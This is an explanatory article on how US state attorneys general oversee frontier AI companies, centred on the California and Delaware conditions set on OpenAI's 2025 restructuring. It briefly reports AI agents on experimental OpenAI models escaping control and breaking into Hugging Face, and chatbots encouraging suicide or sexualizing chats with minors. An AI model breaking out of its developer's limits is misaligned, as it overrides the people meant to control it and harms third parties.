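# State attorneys general as overseers of frontier AI companies

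## The office of state attorney general and its powers over AI companies

A state attorney general is the chief legal officer of a US state. Attorneys general advise state agencies, represent the state in court, and investigate and sue on the public's behalf when a business or charity breaks state law. Since 2024, a growing number of them have used those powers against frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI arm (formerly xAI). Most of the laws they rely on are decades older than the products. Observers disagree about whether such laws can make a company build AI more safely, and much of the disagreement is about what a state has to prove and what a judge may then order.

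### The office

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. The governor appoints one in Alaska, Hawaii, New Hampshire, New Jersey and Wyoming, the legislature chooses one by secret ballot in Maine, and the state supreme court appoints one in Tennessee, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. An elected attorney general answers to voters and can pursue an independent agenda, as MultiState's *AG 101* points out, while an appointed one answers to whoever appointed them. So in most states, a governor who is trying to attract an AI company cannot simply order the attorney general to drop a case against it.

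Most state legislatures cannot easily abolish the office of attorney general, because 45 state constitutions establish it, according to Ballotpedia's *What are the responsibilities of state attorneys general?* (2020). Legislatures can still restrict the office, as Indiana did in 2023 when it barred its attorney general from paying outside lawyers contingency fees.

State attorneys general do mostly civil work. Lama (2019), in *State Attorneys General*, warned against thinking of the attorney general as the state's "top cop", because local prosecutors are part of the office only in Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island. An attorney general does typically control the state's own litigation. The National Association of Attorneys General's *What Attorneys General Do* lists consumer protection and representing the public's interest in charitable trusts among the usual duties, and both have mattered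 a great deal for AI.

A state attorney general enforces state law on behalf of the people of one state. The US attorney general, who heads the Department of Justice, holds a separate federal post and has no authority over state attorneys general. On consumer matters, the closer federal counterpart is the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive practices nationwide.

A state attorney general usually acts after something has gone wrong, against one company at a time, and must persuade a judge or jury unless the company agrees to change. Regulators that write rules in advance work differently. An aviation authority, for example, certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas no attorney general licenses an AI model before release.

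### Charity supervision

A charity has no shareholders to sue its directors when they stray from its purpose, and its beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to do so. State law gives the job to the attorney general. *California Government Code section 12598* gives that office "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts and protecting their assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

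California's attorney general can investigate a charity's transactions and relationships under California *Government Code § 12588*, and can sue to make the charity comply. To win, the state has to show that the people in charge breached their duties or used assets for something other than the stated purpose. It does not have to show that an outsider was harmed. A court can then order compliance and make the defendants pay the state's reasonable legal fees, including the cost of auditors and experts. These awards can be large. *Another Shiner* (2020), by the law firm Downey Brand, describes a "hefty" award to the attorney general in a case over trustees' breach of trust. If a court finds the state's suit frivolous, it may award the charity its costs.

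Under California Government Code section 12591, no court may modify or end a charitable trust unless the attorney general is a party to the case. A charity that wants to restructure therefore has good reason to reach an agreement with the attorney general beforehand.

This power extends to OpenAI because its founders incorporated it in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. It later raised investors' money through a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. In October 2025, a restructuring known as the recapitalization turned that arm into OpenAI Group PBC, and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit that directors must weigh alongside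 shareholders' interests. (California's charity statute uses the same term for a type of nonprofit.) A for-profit PBC is not a charity, so charity supervision applies to OpenAI's business through the foundation that controls it. California's law also covers out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California, so both California and Delaware had a say in the recapitalization.

### Consumer-protection law

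Every state has a statute against unfair or deceptive business practices, and these statutes apply even to companies with no charity in their structure. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act. The California Attorney General lists its remedies as an injunction and a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. The penalty provision, California Business and Professions Code § 17206, extends to anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the state does not always have to wait for the act itself.

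The usual legal theory against AI companies is deception, meaning that the company told the public its product or its testing was safe when it knew otherwise. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, made that argument in the first state lawsuit against OpenAI. His office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal warnings.

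Each violation carries a penalty of only a few thousand dollars, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. New Mexico's case against Meta over child safety on Facebook and Instagram is an example. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records that the judge told jurors to count the people under 18 in the state who used the platform because they had not been properly informed of its risks, or who would not have used it had they known. Users did not have to be injured to be counted. The jury counted 75,000 and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The same count at California's cap would give $187.5 million. WTOP's *New Mexico jury finds Meta violated consumer protection law* (2026) reported that Meta maintains it discloses the risks and told reporters it would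 appeal.

A deception claim requires a misleading statement or omission, so it is harder to bring against a company that promises little about safety. The state then has to argue that the company's conduct was "unfair" or "unlawful" instead.

### Public nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares. New Mexico's older cases involve a horse corral, a smoky junkyard and a dance hall whose patrons left litter and bad smells. Attorneys general have spent years trying to extend the concept to products such as opioids, lead paint and now software.

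The Meta case shows how broadly nuisance law can apply. After the jury trial, Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the nuisance claim without a jury. New Mexico's statute required the state to show both the interference itself and that Meta acted knowingly and without lawful authority. Biedscheid held that a nuisance needs no connection to land. Relying on a 2017 California appeals decision about lead paint, he also held Meta liable as a substantial contributor to a youth mental health crisis, even though other companies and other causes contributed. Future harm can also count, but only if it is "highly probable", and a merely uncertain risk does not justify an injunction. That test could make it hard to use nuisance law against AI disasters that have not happened yet.

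The remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to stop the harm and pay to clean it up. The judge adopted an analogy from Meta's lawyers, that a court may order a polluting factory to stop its emissions but should not demolish it. He barred Meta's AI chatbots from romantic or sexualized conversations with users under 18 in New Mexico, and capped minors at 90 hours a month across Facebook and Instagram. KANW (2026) put the judgment, which pays for an abatement fund, at $567 million. But the judge refused to restrict infinite scroll or autoplay. He wrote that features the whole industry uses were a matter for the legislature or the executive, and that restricting them at one company could damage it unfairly. He also declined to redesign Meta's algorithms, which he compared to putting the factory in receivership. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* noted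 that the safeguards he did order apply only in New Mexico and have no deadline.

Other courts have rejected the approach entirely. In *Oklahoma v. Johnson & Johnson* (2021), the Oklahoma Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment, holding that the state's nuisance statute did not cover making, marketing and selling a product. One justice dissented, arguing that the majority had read the statute too narrowly. Several other state supreme courts have rejected such claims, according to the Federalist Society's *State Court Docket Watch*.

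A New Mexico trial judge's ruling is weak authority compared with a state supreme court's, though neither binds courts in other states. California looks more favorable to nuisance claims because of the lead-paint decision. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that escaped the company's control, pleading both nuisance and violations of the Unfair Competition Law.

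### Subpoenas before a lawsuit

Before suing, an attorney general can demand documents and answers from a company. This authority comes from the same consumer and charity statutes or from general investigative laws, depending on the state. The office has to show only that its demand bears on something it may investigate, not that anyone broke the law. If the company resists, the office has to ask a court to enforce the demand.

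In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. This was a loss-of-control incident, in which AI agents act outside the limits their developer set, without the developer intending it. Steve Marshall, Alabama's attorney general, responded with a subpoena for all potentially relevant documents and data. The Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) cites a possible breach of the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act as the legal basis, so Marshall did not need an AI statute.

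Getting useful answers to a subpoena is harder than issuing one. California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. This is only the state's account, but a company with good lawyers can prolong a dispute over what it must disclose.

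### Acting without new law, and with it

An attorney general can use these powers without new legislation in two very different ways. One is to apply an old general statute to a new product, as New Mexico did. California's and New Jersey's attorneys general announced early on that they meant to do this, when they issued legal advisories on how existing state law applies to AI. Orrick's *State Attorneys General on Applying Existing State Laws to AI* (2025) summarized those advisories. A state that takes this approach has to convince a court that language written for other businesses covers AI companies.

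An attorney general can also accept promises in return for not suing or not objecting. The main example is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI (the California memorandum), in which Bonta agreed not to object to the recapitalization based on OpenAI's representations about governance and safety. No judge had found OpenAI in breach of any obligation before the agreement was made. Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

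An attorney general can negotiate terms that a court would probably never impose. Judge Biedscheid would not order changes to Meta's algorithms, but a company can agree to much more than a judge could order. However, an agreement binds only the company that signs it, and the attorney general needs to have something the company wants. OpenAI wanted to restructure, but a company with no such plans may have little reason to sign.

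Enforcing a new AI statute is simpler than applying older law. The legislature defines the duty in advance and applies it to every company that meets the statute's definition, as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do for frontier developers. The state then has to prove only that a company failed to do what the law required. State AI laws commonly make the attorney general the enforcer. The day after his office won the Meta ruling under older law, Raúl Torrez, New Mexico's attorney general, called it "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still restrict what his office can do to protect children online.

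### Multistate actions

Attorneys general often work in groups. A multistate action is a letter, investigation or lawsuit that several of them undertake together. One or a few lead states usually draft the documents and deal with the company. After the Hugging Face break-in, Iowa's Brenna Bird led a group of 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI, telling it to preserve everything related to the incident, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). The group also demanded that OpenAI stop the tests that had led to the break-in until it could show that it could run them safely.

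When a letter leads to an investigation, the offices normally sign a confidentiality agreement so that they can share documents and split the cost of experts. Each state still decides for itself how to proceed. Alabama, for example, signed Bird's letter and issued its own subpoena later the same month. States can also sue separately. In October 2023, 33 states sued Meta together in federal court while others filed in their own state courts, and New Mexico sued on its own that December. The lead states usually negotiate any settlement, and each of the other states decides whether to accept it. The best-known example is the 1998 tobacco settlement, which 46 states joined.

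Joining a multistate case gives a small office the benefit of a large one's staff and evidence, and a share of any money recovered. An order like New Mexico's applies only within the state, but a company facing thirty states has more reason to change a product everywhere. Joining also offers political cover when attorneys general from both parties sign. The National Association of Attorneys General will endorse legislation only if at least 36 attorneys general from both parties approve.

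Two letters show how large these groups get. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general pressed xAI to do more against nonconsensual sexual images that people made with its Grok chatbot, as described in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. Two months earlier, 36 had asked Congress not to displace state AI laws with federal law (known as preemption), according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). But signing a letter commits an office to very little, so these numbers are weak evidence of how many states would go to trial.

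### Timeline, October 2024 to December 2026

- 9 October 2024: Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opens a review of OpenAI's plan to restructure.
- September 2025: Bonta and Jennings write jointly to OpenAI about reports of harm to children, a letter covered in The Center Square's *CA, Delaware attorneys general concerned about OpenAI*.
- 27–28 October 2025: California signs its memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware issues a Statement of No Objection, its conditional decision not to oppose the recapitalization.
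- 25 November 2025: 36 attorneys general ask Congress not to preempt state AI laws.
- 23 January 2026: 35 attorneys general write to xAI about Grok.
- 24 March 2026: the New Mexico jury trial against Meta ends, with a $375 million verdict for the state.
- 1 June 2026: Florida files the first state lawsuit against OpenAI.
- 6 August 2026: Biedscheid rules that Meta created a public nuisance.
- August 2026: 15 attorneys general write to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in, and Alabama follows with a subpoena on the 24th.
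- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI and calls it a public nuisance, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported; in early December the case has barely begun.

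## How two attorneys general set conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Bonta and Jennings reviewed OpenAI's restructuring for more than a year before reaching agreements with the company in October 2025. OpenAI had originally planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. Under the plan the attorneys general accepted, the nonprofit still appointed the company's directors and could stop the release of a model, and OpenAI had to notify both offices before changing the appointment power.

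### The plan to free the business from the nonprofit

OpenAI's nonprofit created a for-profit arm in 2019 because computing power cost far more than donors would give. According to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to Bonta defending the restructuring, returns to investors and employees were capped, and any profit above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI also warned investors that its duty to the mission came before any obligation to make a profit.

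By 2024, investors wanted a more conventional structure. On 2 October OpenAI announced a $6.6 billion funding round, and Axios reported that investors could ask for their money back if the company did not move to a for-profit structure within two years (*OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever*, 2024). Jennings opened her review a week later and wrote to OpenAI. The company told Axios that it had received the letter and looked forward to continuing the discussions (*OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General*, 2024).

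OpenAI published its plan that December. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the change, points out that this would have left the nonprofit with no more say over the company than any other minority shareholder. Once the nonprofit no longer controlled the business, the attorneys general would have supervised a large grantmaking foundation and had almost no say in how OpenAI developed or released its models.

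### Why both states had authority

Delaware had the simpler claim to oversight because OpenAI, Inc. was a Delaware nonprofit, so Attorney General Jennings could act for its beneficiaries. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted to keep the safety mission ahead of the company's financial interests, preserve the nonprofit's control, and secure it a fair deal in money and access to technology. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company, to analyze the transaction.

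California had authority under its Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act because OpenAI did business and held assets in the state. OpenAI told Bonta that its nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly equity stakes in the for-profit arm. A restructuring that swapped those stakes for new shares was therefore a deal in charitable property, and Bonta could ask whether the charity was getting a fair price and whether the swap served the charity's purpose.

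California Attorney General Bonta's investigation may have begun before Delaware's. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start around spring 2024, months before OpenAI announced a plan.

Nobody settled how far California's authority went. In its May 2025 letter answering a petition from nonprofits and labor leaders who wanted Bonta to act, OpenAI denied breaching any charitable trust. In a footnote, it declined to argue about the scope of his authority or whether California or Delaware law applied, because the two sides were in a "posture of productive cooperation". The footnote mentions the internal affairs doctrine, the rule that a corporation's internal governance follows the law of the state where it incorporated. OpenAI would presumably have used that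 doctrine against Bonta if he had sued. The eventual memorandum defines the directors' duties under Delaware law, avoiding the question, although California's attorney general signed it.

### Deadlines and leverage

Fortune wrote in April 2025 that OpenAI needed approval from both attorneys general. They eventually agreed not to object, which is narrower than approval. The alternative was a lawsuit, which OpenAI had good reasons to avoid even if it expected to win.

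The main reason was timing. In March 2025 OpenAI was finishing a $40 billion funding round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, and it would get the full amount only if it restructured by the end of the year. Reuters' *OpenAI must complete for-profit transition by year-end to raise full $40 billion* (2025) reported that SoftBank could otherwise cut the round to $20 billion. CNBC reported a cut to $30 billion, with SoftBank's own share falling from $30 billion to $20 billion and the other investors' $10 billion unchanged. CNBC's version looks more likely, since it breaks down the total and would explain Reuters' $20 billion figure. A court case that ran into 2026 could therefore have cost OpenAI at least $10 billion, whatever the verdict.

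OpenAI had told Bonta much of this itself in its letter. It wrote that many potential investors had declined to invest because of its structure, and that the investments it did secure were "conditioned on near-term structure changes". OpenAI was arguing for the restructuring to go ahead, but the letter also showed Bonta how much a delay would hurt the company.

A lawsuit from a state would have been more dangerous to OpenAI than the one it already faced from Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a rival AI company. Musk had to show that he had standing, meaning a legal right to bring the claim, whereas an attorney general who supervises charities already has it. According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the judge in Musk's case made clear that she could have blocked the restructuring if he had standing. Delaware disclosed its review in a brief in that case, as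 Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported. Bonta declined to join Musk's suit but continued his own review, according to the news report *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

OpenAI had some leverage too. According to Obsolete, its executives had told the Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it did not get its way, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had promised Bonta not to make that threat. The memorandum's preamble covers jobs and tax revenue at length, and its first paragraph keeps the headquarters of both the nonprofit and the company in California. The possibility of losing OpenAI very likely played some part in the negotiations.

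### From the May 2025 plan to the October documents

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The Delaware Department of Justice attributed the decision to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. OpenAI's letter also mentions talks with both offices and consultation with civic leaders. The two sides therefore agree that the attorneys general influenced the decision, but Musk's lawsuit and the public petitions were pushing in the same direction, and nobody can say which pressure was decisive.

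The letter promised that the nonprofit would have the sole power to appoint the new company's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. But it left many details unspecified. Not For Private Gain (2025) complained to the attorneys general that OpenAI had published too little to judge the plan, so it instead analyzed what Delaware law would require by default.

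The negotiations also covered harm to ChatGPT's users. After reports that the chatbot had encouraged suicides and violent delusions, the two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board in September. They said that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely, and that this "will be required and enforced by our respective offices". They were using charity law, which normally concerns whether a nonprofit's money and property serve its purpose, to make a demand about a product's behavior.

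OpenAI gave formal notice of the recapitalization on 10 and 13 October. Lawyers for Bonta and OpenAI signed the California memorandum on 27 October, and Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection the next day. Microsoft, which could also block the deal, agreed the same day in return for a stake worth about $135 billion and changes to its partnership with OpenAI. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had contracted to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. SoftBank approved the remaining $22.5 billion of its investment, according to Obsolete.

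Not For Private Gain compared the old structure, the December 2024 plan and the final deal. The main differences were these:

| | Structure from 2019 | December 2024 plan | Final deal, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Management of the whole business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints the PBC's directors; approval rights on safety and security |
| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two at best | Mission alone counts on safety and security; directors balance the two elsewhere |
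| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion; no caps | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant; no caps |
| Reach of charity supervision | The business, through the nonprofit | Almost none of the business | The nonprofit's remaining powers, plus the agreed conditions |

The warrant entitles the foundation to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The attorneys general won a great deal compared with the December plan, but the foundation still lost two things it had under OpenAI's previous structure: control over most business decisions and its claim to all the profit above the caps.

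### Control through Class N shares

The California Attorney General's memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. Paragraph 2 deals with the Class N shares, a class of OpenAI Group stock that only the foundation holds. As long as it holds them, the foundation has the sole power to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them.

Only the foundation can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain found that the company's charter allows removal by a two-thirds shareholder vote, although shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Doing so would be hard at present, because if the foundation voted its 26% stake against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares. They would need a smaller percentage if new share issues shrank the foundation's stake.

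Paragraph 7 lists six things that OpenAI Group cannot do without the foundation's written approval. It cannot change its stated mission, amend its corporate governance guidelines, or sell the company or its material assets. It also cannot issue more Class N shares or, with an exception for Class B shares, create new stock that votes on directors. Finally, it cannot make any other change to the charter or bylaws that would disproportionately hurt the Class N holder. The list is longer than the one OpenAI offered in May, and the stock restrictions block some obvious ways of getting around the foundation's power to appoint directors.

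These provisions protect the foundation against the company, but paragraph 2 also lets the foundation's own board decide whether to give up the Class N shares, and with them the foundation's control.

### Safety decisions and the Safety and Security Committee

A PBC's directors normally balance different interests, but under paragraph 8, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when the issue is safety or security. The rule is in both the memorandum and OpenAI Group's charter.

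If a new model does worse than expected in a safety test and a delay would let a competitor launch first, the directors can consider whether releasing it now would be good for humanity, but they are not allowed to count the revenue lost by waiting. A decision about what to charge for the model would normally go back to the ordinary balancing. Decisions in between are open to argument because the memorandum does not define "safety and security", beyond including everything that the Safety and Security Committee does in that role. Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying.

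Paragraphs 9 to 11 keep the committee at the foundation. It oversees safety and security in the development and deployment of models, and it can require safeguards or halt a release even when a model passes the risk thresholds that OpenAI would otherwise apply. This power matters because a company that writes its own thresholds can set them too loosely or fail to foresee a danger.

The foundation and OpenAI Group also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions, and send it to the attorney general. A September 2024 board resolution defines the exact scope of the committee's authority. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) was still asking OpenAI to publish both the resolution and the relevant contract language. Without them, the public has to take the scope of the approval right largely on trust.

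The committee's chair must be a foundation director who does not sit on OpenAI Group's board. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took the role. He may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings as an observer, and he receives whatever its directors regularly receive, plus anything else they get about safety and security. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the memorandum sets no minimum notice period.

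The attorney general cannot halt a release himself. If he thought a model was too dangerous, he would have to persuade the committee, or go to court and argue that its members were failing in their duty to the mission.

Paragraph 13 gives the foundation whatever access to the company's research, models and employees it reasonably needs for its mission, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. A committee of part-time directors needs this help to examine a frontier model properly, but the foundation has to ask for it.

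The memorandum's only sentence on teenagers is in paragraph 12, where OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teens and others. It lists no measures and sets no target. On the day it signed the memorandum, OpenAI also announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis, according to Obsolete, but the memorandum does not include them. The promise is vague compared with the carefully drafted terms on share classes. A court could probably find a breach if OpenAI stopped this work entirely, but it is hard to see how it would find one if OpenAI merely did the work badly.

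### Directors, reports and meetings

When the recapitalization closed, every foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI says the overlap helps "to avoid fragmented governance", but it means that most of the people who are supposed to supervise the company also run it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the for-profit.

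The attorneys general only partly addressed the overlap between the two boards. Paragraph 14 gave OpenAI a year to have one director besides Kolter who serves only on the foundation's board. Directors who serve on both boards must take annual training on the duties they owe to each (paragraph 21). A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But OpenAI Group's board decides whether a relationship is compromising.

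Under paragraph 17, the company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, though Delaware law does not require PBCs to report publicly. Paragraph 18 requires senior people from OpenAI Group to be available to meet privately with Bonta's office every quarter, and members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee twice a year. OpenAI must also give the office timely information about its operations.

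The meetings may be more useful than the report, since a company will tell a regulator things it would not publish. But the memorandum does not specify what information OpenAI has to bring, and it does not mention safety incidents. An attorney general who learns of an incident from the news can ask about it at the next meeting or send a subpoena.

### Notice, costs and disputes

Paragraph 19 requires the foundation to give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control at OpenAI Group, a change to the mission, or a charter amendment that would end the foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduce its Class N rights. Moving either headquarters out of California also requires notice.

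This list is shorter than the one in paragraph 7. For example, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's approval to amend its governance guidelines, but the foundation does not have to tell Bonta before it agrees. The same seems true of a sale of important assets that does not change who controls the company.

The attorney general may hire experts to review a change that requires notice, and the foundation must pay their reasonable costs (paragraph 20). Without this clause, a state office would have to pay from its own budget to analyze a transaction that might be worth hundreds of billions of dollars. However, the charity pays rather than the company that wants the change.

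In return, Bonta promises in paragraph 22 not to object, relying partly on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. His promise also depends on OpenAI having omitted no material facts and on no material change having made its information outdated. In paragraph 28, he repeats that he is relying on OpenAI's statements and reserves all his rights.

If OpenAI had misled Bonta, he could argue that his promise no longer held. But investors have since put in money on the basis of the new structure, so a judge would be reluctant to undo it. A court order enforcing a particular term is a more realistic remedy.

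The memorandum sets no fines for a breach and appoints no independent monitor, so the San Francisco court would decide the remedy. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum does not determine either side's rights in other litigation, so Bonta could still sue OpenAI over other matters after signing it.

### Where Delaware's statement differs

Delaware's Statement of No Objection contains nearly the same conditions. Not For Private Gain compared the two documents paragraph by paragraph and found a Delaware counterpart for almost every commitment in California's. For instance, California's paragraph 8, on safety decisions, is identical to Delaware's paragraph 6 apart from small wording changes such as "PBC directors" for "PBC Board".

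Both documents contain the governance terms, including the 21 days' notice and the right to hire experts at the foundation's expense. The differences concern California's own interests. Only California's document keeps the headquarters in the state, requires notice before they move, and states that the nonprofit holds charitable assets in California for the benefit of Californians.

The two documents also differ in form. California's is an agreement signed by both sides, while Delaware's is a statement by the attorney general explaining why she will not object and on what conditions. This may not matter much in practice, because both offices made clear that their decisions depended on the conditions, according to Obsolete, and both reserved the right to go to court. Jennings told the Financial Times that "we are not shy to go into the courtroom".

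Having two documents gives some protection, because if a future attorney general in one state lost interest, the other could still enforce almost all of the same terms. Delaware may also be the stronger place to argue about directors' duties, since those duties come from Delaware law.

Both documents require OpenAI Group to adopt the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that OpenAI published in 2018. In it, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project, and start helping it, if that project shares its values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Not For Private Gain recounted that a lawyer in Jennings' office called the charter "one of the key concessions". The group also warned that the promise would legally bind OpenAI Group only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

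### A worked example: removing the foundation's right to appoint directors

Suppose OpenAI Group is preparing to go public, and its advisers say investors will pay more for shares if ordinary shareholders elect the board. The directors draft a charter amendment that would end the foundation's sole right to appoint them.

Under paragraph 7, OpenAI Group needs the foundation's written approval to adopt the amendment, because the amendment would hurt only the holder of the Class N shares. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. When they vote as foundation directors, they must act in support of the mission and cannot approve the amendment simply because it would raise the share price.

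The foundation's board must notify Bonta's office at least 21 days before it consents, and Delaware's document requires the same notice to Jennings' office. The notice to California must include all the material facts, or it does not count as filed and the 21 days do not begin. A complete notice that arrives at 6 p.m. on a Friday counts as filed on the next business day, normally Monday, and the 21 days run from then.

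Bonta's office can now ask for more information and hire experts at the foundation's expense. It might want an investment bank to estimate what the appointment right is worth, and a specialist in charity law to advise on whether the mission can be safe without that right. No paragraph says that the foundation must wait for the attorney general's determination or follow it. Paragraph 20 does refer to his costs in "making the determination", and a state lawyer could argue that this phrase implies a power of approval, but the argument would be weak.

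The memorandum gives Bonta notice and time to respond but not a veto. The foundation may consent on the 22nd day even if he has written back that he is strongly opposed.

To stop the amendment, he would have to sue, probably before the 21 days were up, and ask a judge to block it while the case went on. He could bring a dispute under the memorandum in San Francisco, but he would probably have a better claim under charity law that the foundation's directors were breaching their duties by giving away control of the company without a good reason connected to the mission. It would help him that most of them also served on OpenAI Group's board. Jennings could make a similar claim in Delaware.

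The directors would answer that raising money more easily helps the company ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. OpenAI made that argument in its 2025 letter, and a judge might accept it. If so, the foundation would keep its shares but no longer choose the people who run the company, and the attorneys general would lose much of their power over the business.

The foundation could also try to get the same result by giving up its Class N shares. Paragraph 19 does not mention this. Bonta would have to argue that giving up the shares amounted to a change of control, which does require notice. He would probably be right, since whoever appoints the board controls the company, but OpenAI could contest it.

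The case might never reach a judge. A company that has set a date to list its shares would have to tell investors about a state lawsuit over who controls its board, and every week of delay could cost it money. OpenAI negotiated when it was in much the same position in 2025.

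## The view that attorneys general can secure safety commitments under existing law

The October 2025 agreements are the main evidence that attorneys general can secure safety commitments from a frontier AI company under existing law. Bonta and Jennings acted on the view that they could, and the groups that petitioned them in 2025 wanted them to go further. Legal scholars had made a similar argument about online privacy years earlier.

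Bonta told a business conference in September 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were "a top priority for our office" (Cheng, 2026, *California AG Rob Bonta 'Looking Very Closely' at OpenAI, Anthropic*). He sued OpenAI less than seven weeks later. But he also said that Congress could provide more safeguards. He does not seem to think existing law is enough, but he thinks an attorney general need not wait for a new law to act.

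### Old statutes and new technology

Consumer-protection statutes do not list technologies, so an attorney general can apply them to products invented after the laws passed. The best-documented precedent is privacy. *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (Citron, 2016) draws on material obtained from 42 states through records requests, and on interviews with attorneys general from four states and current and former staff from thirteen. It finds that attorneys general set many of the basic rules for handling personal data, often before federal agencies did, and that general consumer-protection statutes remained crucial to their work.

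The Federal Trade Commission dropped its investigation of how DoubleClick, an online advertising company, tracked web users because the company had broken no promise. Ten attorneys general sued anyway in 2001, arguing that tracking people without clear notice was unfair in itself. DoubleClick agreed to adopt a privacy policy, let users opt out of its cookies and undergo annual privacy audits for three years. An attorney general could try the same argument against an AI company that promises little about safety. However, DoubleClick settled, so the case does not show that a judge would have accepted the argument.

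Using an existing statute also saves time, because no legislature has to vote. Congress never passed a comprehensive data protection law, and *Settling Data Protection Law* (Dishman, 2021) describes attorneys general as increasingly prominent in the field. They can move faster than a federal commission. Kathleen McGee, who ran the internet bureau in the New York attorney general's office, told Citron that it was easier to move cases forward without "the politics of five commissioners". Jennings published conditions for OpenAI just over a year after opening a review.

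### Facts that outsiders cannot see

Attorneys general can issue subpoenas "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", as Citron writes, quoting the Supreme Court. Courts in some states also let them send demands to people who are not suspects but probably know something useful. California's charity statute lets the attorney general make people testify under oath.

In December 2024, Bonta's office wrote to OpenAI asking what its assets were worth and how it planned to transfer them out of the nonprofit, according to The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company*. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen had estimated that a for-profit should pay at least $30 billion for control of OpenAI, but he, like other outsiders, had no access to the company's books.

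OpenAI's critics went to the attorneys general partly because those officials had the power to get answers. The open letter Not for Private Gain (2025) listed 13 questions that OpenAI had not answered in public. One was what had changed since May 2023, when Altman told Congress that the nonprofit structure kept the company focused on its mission. Another was whether any director would receive equity under the new plan.

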